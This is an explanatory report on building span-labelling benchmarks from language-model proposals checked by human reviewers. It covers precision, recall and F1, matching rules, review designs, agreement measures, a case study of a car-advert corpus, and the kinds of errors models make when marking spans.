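# Language-model labels with human review in evaluation benchmarks: errors, precision, recall and validation

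## How is a benchmark built from model-proposed labels and human review?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with answers attached. Developers run an AI system on the items and score its output against the answers. In many language tasks, the answers are labels on spans. A span is a stretch of text with a set start and end, such as a person's name in a news story, "heated seats" in a car advert, or the sentences of a podcast in which the host promotes a sponsor. People used to mark all of these by hand. Many benchmark builders now have a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write it, mark the spans first, and then ask people to check the result.

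A proposed label is one that a model has assigned and no person has yet looked at. An assisted label is one that a person decides while seeing the model's proposal, and a blind label is one that a person decides without having seen any model's proposal. Gold labels are those that people have decided and the benchmark's builders treat as the truth. Silver labels come from a machine and have had little or no human checking.

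Builders use models mainly to save money and time. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) at marking errors in short machine-written texts such as weather forecasts. The crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129.1 seconds per text, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 and took 21.8 seconds. Those figures exclude human review, which reduces the savings, though by how much is less certain. In *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026), specialists in biomedical terms needed around 30 minutes per document on their own, and 10 to 15 minutes when a small model had already marked the text. The trial covered ten documents, and some of the gain may come from the specialists' practice on earlier ones. For labels that only doctors can give,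 *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes model assistance as "increasingly a necessity", and also shows that label quality can change an evaluation's conclusions.

### From guidelines to test data

Building a benchmark starts with guidelines, the written rules on what to mark, such as whether the span for "Dr Smith" includes the title, or whether a feature counts if the seller only hints at it. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) describe the usual division of labour from their work at Meta. Researchers or product owners write the guidelines, annotators do most of the labelling, and auditors, who are more experienced annotators, accept or reject the labels and send poor work back with comments. When a model proposes labels, the guidelines also go into its prompt. Kasner and colleagues tested the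 effect of removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt on 84 texts that they had labelled themselves. The match with their own labels (an F1 score, explained below) fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for one model and from 0.25 to 0.20 for another. Builders can also use the model to test the guidelines. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model labels a small development set, a strict comparison with gold labels exposes the errors, and the guidelines are revised again.

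Next, the model reads each document and proposes labels, usually as a structured list with the text of each span, a category and sometimes a reason. A program finds each span's text in the document and records where it starts and ends.

Software then checks for output that cannot be valid, such as a broken format, a category that is not on the list, or words that do not occur in the text. The checks for *FLUID* (2026), a dataset about guiding people through practical tasks, also reject time intervals of zero length and events in an impossible order. A correctly formatted label on the wrong words passes these checks, so people review the labels next.

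When reviewers disagree, builders can settle the label by discussion, a majority vote or a third person. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a set of questions about online discussion threads, reports the full counts for one such process. One contributor wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first answer. The two answers matched for 1,419 of 1,553 candidates. A third reviewer looked at the 134 mismatches, after which the builders kept 43 and removed 91. Removing disputed items leaves more reliable answers, but it also makes a benchmark easier if those items were the hard ones. Some pipelines resolve far fewer disagreements than the word "gold" suggests. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a multilingual dataset with two annotators and a third pass that ran only on some items. On 94.9% of the audited items, the final gold version matched one annotator's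 version character for character. Where the annotators differed and no third pass ran, the gold label could just be annotator A's.

Finally, the builders divide the items into training and test data and publish them. Before or after release, they may run an audit, which checks a random sample of finished labels. The LongSocialBench team audited 100 released items and found no wrong answers and two that needed rewording. Other teams put the human effort earlier. For *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark about what characters in stories believe, 11 annotators spent roughly 1,100 hours defining the scheme, labelling trial stories and choosing models. The models then labelled the benchmark's 895 stories, and nobody separately audited the result. The annotators' work is therefore good evidence of how the method performs on the trial stories but only indirect evidence about the released labels.

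### Precision, recall and F1

Take an invented benchmark of 500 documents that contain 1,000 true spans. A model proposes 1,050 spans, and 850 of them are right. The other 200 are false positives, labels where none belongs. The model has also failed to find 150 of the 1,000 true spans; these are missed spans, or false negatives. Three measures describe the result:

- Precision = right labels / all labels given = 850 / 1,050 = 81.0%
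- Recall = right labels / all true spans = 850 / 1,000 = 85.0%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 82.9%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is closer to the lower of the two. A system therefore cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything, or by labelling only the span it is most confident about. *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans* (Ortmann, 2022) gives an equivalent formula, which is twice the number of correct labels divided by the sum of twice the number of correct labels and the number of errors. Here that is 1,700 / (1,700 + 200 + 150), again 82.9%.

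All three numbers depend on what counts as correct. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, gives the example "Unless Karl Smith resigns", where the true span is "Karl Smith" but the system marks "Unless Karl Smith". Exact matching requires the right boundaries and category, so this counts as both a false positive and a missed span. Partial matching requires only an overlap and the right category, so the same answer is fully correct. For applications where a near miss is still useful, Ortmann suggests counting it as half a correct label, a quarter of a false positive and a quarter of a missed span. Kasner and colleagues give credit by shared characters. The system marked 17 characters, including all 10 in the name, so precision is 10/17 and recall is 10/10.

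| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half credit for a near miss | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Credit by shared characters | 59% | 100% | 74% |
| Partial match, any overlap counts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Near misses are common enough that the way they are scored matters. Manning counted 887 errors by his own name recogniser on a standard news test, and in 649 of them the system had found a real name but got its boundaries, its category or both wrong. Exact matching counts each of these as at least two errors but a missed name as only one, so a system scores better by leaving out names it is uncertain about. When Ortmann counted each near miss by a German name recogniser as one error, the recogniser's F1 rose from 85.05% to 88.80% with no change in its output.

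The right matching rule depends on the use. *Named Clinical Entity Recognition Benchmark* (2024) recommends strict matching for removing personal details from medical records, where half a name left in the text can still identify a patient, and partial matching where an extra word does not change the meaning. A paper's definition of "exact" also needs checking. *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false claims in news, uses the word for a method that cuts overlapping spans into pieces. If one annotator marks "cause serious long term" and another marks "long term side effects", they agree on the middle piece and differ on the outer two, which gives an F1 of 50%, compared with zero under ordinary exact matching.

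The running example uses exact matching. Suppose 60 of the model's 200 false positives are near misses of this kind, each overlapping a different one of the 150 missed spans. Partial matching would then count 910 proposals as correct, and F1 would rise from 82.9% to 88.8%.

### What each review design can repair

Benchmark builders may use "human review" to mean very different tasks. The table shows how each task would affect the running example, including its 60 near misses, if reviewers made no mistakes.

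| What reviewers do | Errors they can remove | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Accept or reject every proposal | False positives | 100% | 85.0% |
| Accept, reject or correct | False positives, wrong boundaries and categories | 100% | 91.0% |
| Correct, and search the text | All of these and missed spans | 100% | 100% |
| Correct only uncertain cases | Errors among the flagged cases | 81.0–100% | 85.0–91.0% |
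| Accept or reject a sample of 100 | False positives in the sample | about 82.4% | 85.0% |

Accept-or-reject review is the quickest. Perfect reviewers would reject all 200 false positives and keep the 850 correct proposals, raising precision to 100% and F1 to 91.9% while recall stayed at 85%. The 150 missed spans would still be missing because reviewers had no reason to look for them. Rejecting a near miss also removes the only sign that a true span was there. The acceptance rate, the share of proposals that reviewers keep, would be 81.0% whether the model had missed 150 spans or 1,500.

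Accept-or-reject review also makes it easiest for reviewers to simply accept the model's label. People tend to move towards a suggestion they have seen, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this effect, called anchoring, for model suggestions. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three people each checked all 60 labels that a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had given to failed plans, and they confirmed every one. The paper rightly calls this confirmation and doesn't claim independent agreement. The review tool in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) makes it slightly harder to accept the model's label by showing it without an approve button, so reviewers must choose a label from the full list themselves.

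Reviewers can keep more of the proposed labels if they can correct them as well as accept or reject them. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), a person reviewed 251 test questions with machine-suggested labels, accepted 94, revised 156 and rejected one. If the reviewer could only accept or reject, those 156 questions would have been either dropped or mislabeled. In the running example, correcting the 60 near misses raises recall to 91.0%. The remaining 90 missed spans have no nearby proposal to correct.

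To find the labels a model missed, someone has to read the text itself. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, had annotators review car adverts that a model had already marked, adding the features it had missed and splitting spans that wrongly joined two. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, did the same with whole documents. Models tagged 257 research papers by topic, and the researchers then checked the support for every tag and looked for missing ones. This review uses up much of the time the model saved, because reviewers have to read every line to find missing spans. They will also overlook some, so the 100% in the table is an upper limit, and the actual recall has to be measured separately.

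Reviewing only uncertain cases saves the most human time on a large collection. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had two models transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. If the models gave the same answer for a field, the system accepted it; if not, a person decided. The system accepted more than 85% of 13,595 fields this way. If the models err independently, at rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, they give the same wrong answer on at most 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%, of fields. Yi calls these silent errors. If the first model instead repeated every one of the second model's errors, the silent error rate would be 4.4%, more than eleven times as high. Yi's design therefore sends a random selection of the accepted fields to a person as a running check.

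A directory has a known set of fields, such as name, address and consulting hours. Free text has no such list, so two models can overlook the same span without creating a conflict for anyone to resolve. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang et al., 2026) nevertheless applies the method to free text on a large scale, releasing 168,061 labels for the values that people and institutions express in news stories. Agreement between models settled 46.36% of the labels, a second round of model checking settled 44.66%, and people decided 8.98%. The paper calls all of them "gold", although most are silver by the definitions above.

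Checking a random sample of the model's proposals gives an estimate of how accurate the rest are, but corrects few errors. In the running example, a person who checks 100 random proposals will find about 19 false positives, and deleting them raises precision from 81.0% to about 82.4%. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, took its labels from a model at every step. One team member then checked ten items from each of eleven steps, with the model's label in view, and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. Nine other steps had not yet been checked.

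One project can combine several of these designs. For the labels on spoken utterances in FLUID, annotators reviewed every model proposal in one of its two datasets and audited labels taken from the consensus of four models in the other.

### How builders measure agreement

When two people label the same items, builders report their agreement, meaning how often they decide alike. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance, and divides by the most that the subtraction could have left:

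kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, a human annotator and Anthropic's model Claude agreed on whether to keep or reject 250 of 251 questions, or 99.6%. But one rejected a single question and the other rejected two, and annotators who rejected that rarely at random would still agree 98.8% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.66. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two Luxembourgish speakers agreed on only 414 of 500 sentences, or 82.8%, but their kappa was also 0.66. Their verdicts were more evenly spread, so chance alone would produce agreement on only about half of the sentences.

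Kappa requires a fixed list of items that both annotators judge, and there is no such list when they mark spans in running text. They agree on many stretches of text that both leave unmarked, but there is no single way to count them. In "resigned on Monday", the stretches that are not a person's name could number one, three or six, depending on whether one counts the phrase, its words or every possible run of words. GATE's *IAA Measures for Classification Tasks*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program from the University of Sheffield, gives this as the reason people do not compute kappa for names. Counting single words does not solve the problem. *Wojood* (2022), a study of names in Arabic text, explains that most words carry no label, so including them inflates kappa, while leaving them out makes it too low.

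The usual substitute is pairwise F1, which treats one annotator's spans as correct and scores the other's against them. If Anna marks 100 spans, Ben marks 80, and 72 are identical, Ben's precision is 90%, his recall is 72% and F1 is 80%. F1 is the same whichever annotator is treated as correct, because swapping the roles only swaps precision and recall, as noted in the evaluation of the biomedical search tool *RLIMS-P*. Ventirozos and colleagues used this measure on car adverts and found 84.7% agreement on the 514 that at least three people had annotated.

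Pairwise F1 does not correct for chance agreement, but a shared starting point affects it more than chance does. The annotators of the car adverts all started from spans a model had marked, so some of their agreement may come from the model. In the running example, two reviewers who could only accept or reject the model's spans, and who made no mistakes, would keep the same 850 spans. Their pairwise F1 would be 100%, even though both sets of labels would lack the same 150 true spans.

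## How was one such corpus of car advertisements built and checked?

Auto-Features, the corpus of car adverts described above, went through most of these steps, and Ventirozos and colleagues measured many of them. They took the adverts from Autotrader UK, a large British car-selling website, and published the corpus in November 2026. Knowing which features an advert mentions helps with pricing and helps manufacturers see which features are gaining popularity.

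Cars have no common list of features. Heated seats may be standard on one model, optional on another and unavailable on a third. Each advert therefore comes with a catalogue of about 150 features for that exact version of the car. For each feature, a system has to find the span of text in the advert that expresses it or answer that there is none. If the feature is "Cruise Control" and the advert reads "heated seats cruise control", the right answer is "cruise control". The recorded answer is "none" for roughly 92% of these questions.

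Those "none" answers come from a closed-world rule. If no annotator linked a feature to a span, the corpus records that the advert does not mention it. Annotators therefore don't have to rule out 150 features one by one, but any missed link becomes a wrong answer in the benchmark. Each step below could lose a true feature.

### Marking the spans

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, read each advert first. It marked the feature mentions, sorted the catalogue into groups of related features, and shortlisted catalogue entries for each mention. A program then checked the output. If the format was broken, a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, repaired the output. If the output contained made-up content, the larger model started again from the original prompt. After a set number of failed attempts, the program stopped retrying.

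This recovery loop catches invalid output, but it misses unmarked mentions, because output that leaves a mention unmarked is still valid. The team gives no figure for how many mentions the first pass missed. It did find that its groups of catalogue features left out 40% of a catalogue on average, and it had to put the missing features back with a clustering algorithm. *Auto-AdvER* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash against hand labels for the car's condition, its history and the seller's offers. With half credit for partial matches, the model's precision was 72.4% and its recall only 49.9%. The first pass for Auto-Features probably did better, since it used a newer model and the name of a feature is easier to spot than a phrase like "tyre tread is low". Nobody can now rerun that pass to check, because Google retired Gemini 1.5 Pro in September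 2025 and, according to its release notes, shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026.

More than 40 students, mostly on master's courses, looked for what the model had missed. They earned workshop credits and did not have to be car experts. They saw each advert with the model's spans already marked and the car's specification beside it. They reviewed 1,538 adverts.

Because the students all started from the model's spans, their 84.7% agreement on what to mark may partly reflect its suggestions. *AutoSpecNER* (Lee, Ventirozos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related corpus, offers a rough comparison. Three people marked 100 similar adverts, apparently without model proposals, and reached 91.5% agreement. This doesn't show that suggestions lower agreement, because the three were researchers on the project and were marking makes, model names and years, which sellers write in fairly standard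 ways. To measure the model's influence, the Auto-Features team would have needed students to mark some adverts without seeing the model's suggestions.

Lee and colleagues also found in their pilot that annotators' main error was leaving spans out, so they had annotators reread every advert to look for missed ones. The Auto-Features team doesn't describe any such rereading or report how many spans the students added. That number would have been the simplest sign of how hard the students searched.

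Reviewers can add very few missing labels even when told to add them. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, studied DocRED, a dataset of relations between the people, places and other things named in Wikipedia articles. In 96 of its documents, the original reviewers, whose job included adding missing relations, had kept 1,167 machine-suggested relations and added 47. Two experts then checked every pair of names from scratch and found 3,308 relations in total. Adverts should be much easier to search, since they average 151 words, while a DocRED document contains about 360 pairs of names to consider.

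### Linking spans to the catalogue

About a week later, annotators linked the spans to catalogue entries. For each span they saw about 16 candidates, ranked with the help of the model's groups, and could choose none, one or several. Several can be right, because a catalogue may list the same feature under two similar names. They could not choose an entry missing from the candidates, which is another way a true feature could end up as "none".

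This stage produced about 5,400 linking records from 473 adverts. The team dropped adverts in which a large share of spans had no link, and the remaining 430 became the human-labelled part of the corpus. In these adverts, 53 of 5,364 spans (1.0%) never received a linking decision. Under the closed-world rule, these spans count as features the advert does not mention.

Omissions by the annotators are a bigger concern. More than one person answered 108 of the linking tasks, giving 118 pairs of answers to compare. The answers differed in 56 pairs, and in 53 of those one person had linked something that the other had left out. Some of the extra links were surely mistakes. But most spans had only one annotator, so nobody else could add a link that person overlooked.

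### Testing the model as an annotator

The students had corrected another 9,627 spans that nobody had linked. The team used Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in July 2026, to link them. They first tested it on 1,301 records that students had already linked, giving it the same lists of candidates. Kappa suits this task, unlike span marking, because each listed candidate requires a yes-or-no decision.

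| Measure | Two students | Student and model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical choices | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.641 | 0.682 |
| 95% interval for kappa | 0.549–0.725 | 0.653–0.708 |
| Sample | 108 tasks | 1,301 records |

The model appears to agree with students better than students agree with each other, but the two columns come from different samples, and the 108 tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. The intervals also overlap. Ventirozos and colleagues therefore claim only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator, which is fair. Since the model later redid all 5,440 linking records, they could probably have made a closer comparison by measuring its agreement with students on the 108 shared tasks alone.

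Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a formal version of that comparison in *AltRA-Test*. They take items that at least three people have labelled and replace one person's label on each item with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the group falls by no more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Auto-Features has nearly that many tasks, but most of them have only two human answers. With a standard prompt, models passed in only 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset tested.

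The Auto-Features team also developed the model's prompt on the same 1,301 records, which can inflate a test score. That seems to have mattered little, because kappa across all 5,440 records was 0.687. The first prompt told the model to link only clear matches. Its precision against the students' links was 84.2% and its recall 56.9%. A second prompt asked for every plausible candidate, and the model linked the word "alloys" to 23 different wheels. The final version asked for every candidate that the advert and specification supported, which gave 78.7% precision and 63.3% recall. The model still missed more than a third of the students' links. However, when the team examined disagreements on spans with several links, most came from students who had added features that the advert only implied, or had linked the wrong thing.

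The team then used the model to screen the annotators. A rule fixed in advance would flag a person only for poor agreement with both the model and other people, but it flagged nobody because few people had enough shared tasks. The team departed from the rule and removed two of the 44 annotator accounts for poor agreement with the model alone. One had a kappa of 0.03 on 6 records and the other 0.23 on 24. Reading those records by hand confirmed the problem. For example, one of the removed links connected the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. The team replaced all 30 records with the model's answers. Screening people against a model could remove someone who disagrees with it for good reasons. It also raises the agreement between people and model by construction, though here kappa rose only from 0.687 to 0.693.

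### Letting the model link alone

Gemini 3.6 Flash then linked the 9,627 remaining spans. Nobody had prepared short lists for these spans, so the model chose from up to 100 catalogue entries, 93 on average, compared with about 16 in the test. A longer list is less likely to leave out the right entry but includes many more wrong ones, so the test's kappa of 0.682 may not hold for these spans.

| Part of the corpus | Adverts | Who marked the spans | Who linked them |
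|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 430 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, then students | Students, except for the 30 replaced records |
| Model-labelled | 925 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, then students | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

The two parts share 99 adverts, which makes 1,256 in all. Including the 1,301 test records, the model-labelled part contains 10,928 records. A program removed 3 links to entries outside the list that the model had received, so the model almost never invented a catalogue entry. This check could not detect a wrong choice from the list.

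To look for wrong choices, the team gave 1,000 random records, containing 1,445 links, to two models from other companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 rejected 1.5% of the links and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected 2.3%. They agreed on 17 rejections (1.2% of the links), including one from "electric mirrors" to a mirror that dims automatically. The judges could reject a link only if they were confident it was wrong, and had to accept a broader feature than the one in the advert. The linking prompt was stricter. The team warns against reading the remaining 98% as precision.

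Using two judges from different companies also gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Claude and GPT may therefore accept some of Gemini's wrong links.

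The authors state that the audit did not check for missed links. They sampled only from the 7,743 records in which Gemini chose at least one entry. The other 1,884 spans, for which it chose none, are an obvious place to look for missed links.

### What the labels did to the test scores

About 65% of the labels in the benchmark's main test sets come from Gemini, and the rest come from people. The team trained and tested two systems on this mix of labels. Qwen3.5-4B, a small openly available language model, reached an F1 of 63.9% on exact spans. DeBERTa-v3, an older kind of model that tags words instead of writing an answer, reached 59.0%. These scores partly measure how well each system reproduces Gemini's choices. The team doesn't report the same comparison on human labels alone, so it is unclear whether Qwen would keep the same lead on them.

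After training on 814 model-labelled adverts, Qwen scored 55.2% on 210 adverts labelled by students and 68.4% on a separate set of model-labelled adverts. The labels can't explain all of this 13.2-point gap because the adverts also differed, although the mix of common and rare features explains only about one point of it. Gemini's own links scored 70.2% against the students' labels, but Gemini had the advantage of starting from spans that the students had corrected.

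The experiment did not include a system trained only on human labels, so the 55.2% result shows that a system can learn something useful from Gemini's links, but not how much better or worse it would have done with students' links. Such a system would have had at most 220 adverts to train on, since 210 of the 430 human-labelled adverts were already in the test set.

The students' labels also contained errors. On the 210 adverts, Qwen missed 962 features, and in 674 cases it marked a feature where the students' label was "none". The team examined 60 disagreements and traced about a third to errors in the human labels. Many of the supposed false positives were correct, such as linking the feature "Immobiliser" to the word "Immobiliser" in the advert. In that case, an annotator had left out the link, the closed-world rule turned the omission into "none", and the benchmark counted Qwen's correct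 answer as wrong.

Missing labels can change scores a lot. When Huang and colleagues tested one system, ATLOP, against more complete labels for DocRED, its precision rose from 66.3% to 90.3%, because many answers previously marked wrong were right. Its recall fell from 59.1% to 29.5%, because there were far more relations to find. Auto-Features is unlikely to be missing nearly as many labels, but the team's check of 60 disagreements doesn't show how many are missing, because if the students and Qwen both overlooked a feature, they agreed on "none" and the benchmark counted that as correct.

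## What mistakes do language models make when they mark spans?

When Gemini linked features in Auto-Features, its most common mistake was leaving links out. On other tasks, models mark too much, or find the right span but get its boundaries wrong. The mix of mistakes matters to benchmark builders because reviewers who can only accept or reject a model's spans can't add the ones it missed.

An invented example is the sentence "Dr Ana Ruiz will join Baxter in Leeds in May". Its true spans are "Ana Ruiz", "Baxter" and "Leeds", because the guidelines cover people, organisations and places and exclude titles from names.

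| Error | What the model does | How exact matching counts it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Labels "May" as a person | One false positive |
| Missed span | Leaves out "Leeds" | One missed span |
| Wrong boundary | Labels "Dr Ana Ruiz" as a person | One of each |
| Wrong category | Labels "Baxter" as a person | One of each |
| Text not in the document | Returns "Anna Ruiz" as a person | One missed span, if software drops the label |

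The last error is easy to overlook. Suppose that in the running example software had discarded 20 misspelled names before reviewers saw the 1,050 proposals. Those 20 would be among the 150 missed spans, and reviewers would not know that the model had found them. Builders can recover such spans with little effort if they keep a list of what the software discards.

How often each error occurs depends on the text and the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) compares model labels with gold labels on four datasets of names. The table gives some of the results for one model, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B, as shares of all its errors.

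| Text | Prompt | Missed | False positive | Wrong category | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Schema | 27% | 16% | 29% | 28% |
| News | Basic | 17% | 43% | 32% | 8% |
| Biomedical | Schema | 63% | 19% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Wikipedia | Automatically refined | 14% | 64% | 12% | 10% |

The biomedical dataset has only two categories, chemicals and diseases, which are hard to confuse. The news dataset has four, including a "miscellaneous" category with rules that few people would guess. In an example from *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B labelled "Permian" a place, although the guidelines put words derived from names under miscellaneous. The model had probably learned to associate the word with a region and applied that association instead of the rule.

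### Getting a span out of a model

A language model answers in text and has no built-in way to point at part of its input, so a builder has to work out each span's position from what the model writes. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the usual methods into three families.

| Method | What the model writes for "Ana Ruiz" | Typical failure |
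|---|---|---|
| Inline markers | The whole sentence again, with tags around the name | Changes the text while copying it |
| Character positions | Person, from 3 to 11 | Miscounts |
| Quoted text | Person, "Ana Ruiz" | Misquotes, or quotes words that occur twice |

When models mark spans by character position, the boundaries are mostly wrong. Models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they have to estimate how many characters came before a word. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, the positions for an error in a Czech translation began in the middle of one word and ended in the middle of another. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) asked four models for both the positions and the text of each translation error. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted text.

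With inline markers, the model doesn't have to count positions in the text, but it has to copy the document exactly. Models tend to correct typos and capitalization as they copy, which can shift later positions and leave a span that no longer matches the original. Copying also makes the output long, since a model must write out a whole news article to mark three phrases in it.

Quoted text is shorter and easy to check. It usually fails because the model makes a small correction. Where a text had "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, Llama 3.3 returned "Saint-Gaudens". A strict search for that quotation finds nothing, so the correct answer counts as a missed span. When a word repeats, as in "May will join in May", the quotation "May" doesn't show which of the two words the model is marking.

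Semin and colleagues tested the methods on names, learners' grammar mistakes, translation errors and an artificial task in which the same words recur and only some occurrences count. These are the F1 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with credit by shared characters:

| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline markers | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Character positions | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
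| Positions, with numbers printed in the text | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
| Quoted text | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Quoted text and which occurrence | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

Marking spans by plain character positions came last or nearly last on every task. Asking the model which occurrence it meant helped a lot when words recurred but barely helped with names. Every method scored badly on translation errors, so the main difficulty there was probably deciding what was wrong.

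If the marked text appears more than once and the model doesn't say which occurrence it means, the software needs a rule. Almaghout and colleagues took the first match, which will sometimes be the wrong one. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, marked every match. His system removes identifying details from medical notes, and a patient's name needs removing each time it appears. In a benchmark, marking every match could produce several false positives from one correct answer.

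Semin and colleagues also built a method that stops a model from quoting text that isn't in the input. It raised the F1 of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 12.1 to 17.4 when marking grammar mistakes, where the texts had unusual spacing, but lowered it from 74.1 to 73.3 when marking names. The method needs the model's internal scores, which GPT-5-mini doesn't provide.

### Six models compared with people

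Kasner and colleagues compared models with people on three tasks:

- **Generated texts:** errors in short texts that models had written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. Crowdworkers marked 1,200 of them, using six categories such as "contradictory" and "misleading".
- **Translations:** major and minor errors in 2,854 translations from English, which professional translators had marked.
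- **Propaganda:** techniques such as loaded language and appeals to fear in 100 news articles, averaging 914 words. Experts had marked 18 categories.

The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each returned quoted text, a category and a reason.

The models' agreement with people was moderate at best. When only spans with the right category counted, the highest F1 was 0.33 on generated texts (o3-mini), 0.26 on translations (Claude) and 0.14 on propaganda (Gemini). When the category was ignored, the same models scored 0.46, 0.37 and 0.34, so much of the disagreement on propaganda was about which technique a passage used.

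People also disagreed with each other. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 generated texts, their average F1 was only 0.44. The three best models mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers had passed a test that 180 of 230 candidates failed. On propaganda, the experts were clearly ahead of the models. Before settling their differences, the experts reached an agreement of 0.31 on gamma, a measure that pairs up two sets of spans and penalises differences in position and category, while the best model reached 0.20.

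The researchers then judged a sample of the spans themselves, without seeing which model had marked each one. The sample included 108 model spans from each of two tasks and 108 crowdworker spans.

| Verdict | Models, generated texts | Crowdworkers, generated texts | Models, propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48% | 45% | 51% |
| Partly correct | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Wrong category | 12% | 16% | 13% |
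| Incorrect | 24% | 29% | 29% |
| Undecidable | 3% | 6% | 2% |

Models and crowdworkers made errors at a similar rate. The researchers checked equal numbers of spans from each category, which gave rare categories extra weight, so the 48% is not the models' precision. They also checked only marked spans, so the results give no information about missed ones. Models that reason at length before answering did better, with 56% of their spans correct against 43% for the others.

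Many of the wrong spans came from strict or literal readings. Models marked rounded numbers as misleading, stray web formatting as propaganda, and opinions such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. Clearer guidelines might prevent these mistakes. Others were less excusable. One model wrote that the data contained no wind speeds when it did, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error with the explanation that the passage was correct.

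### Too many spans or too few

Models marked too much on one task and too little on another. The table shows the average number of spans per text.

| Annotator | Generated texts | Translations | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5 | 0.7 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| o3-mini | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
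| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.1 | 0.8 | 18.5 |

On translations, every model marked more than the professionals, who left 66% of the texts unmarked. Llama left only 6% unmarked. For seven of the eight language pairs with separate figures, the models averaged 1.1 to 1.5 spans per translation and people 0.2 to 0.7. The exception was Icelandic, where the models averaged 1.9 and people 2.5, possibly because the translations were worse.

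When marking propaganda, five of the six models marked far fewer spans than the experts, and Gemini marked more. Span counts can mislead here because the spans differ in length. Llama's averaged 92 characters and the experts' 40, so Llama marked almost as much text in total, about 53,000 characters compared with the experts' 58,000. Llama often marked a whole sentence where an expert marked a phrase. A reviewer would need to split or trim such a span, which takes longer than accepting or rejecting it. The same could happen with advertising passages, which also lack fixed boundaries.

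Newer models still agree with people about translation error spans less than people agree with each other. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B in a 2026 study. On one public dataset, the F1 for span overlap was 0.51 between two people and 0.39 to 0.44 between models and people. The difference was larger for minor errors, with an F1 of 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people.

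The study also found an error that all four models shared, so having the models vote would not have caught it. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The prompt told the models to score any translation in the wrong variety zero, as the human annotators did, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right.

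### What counts as an error when people disagree

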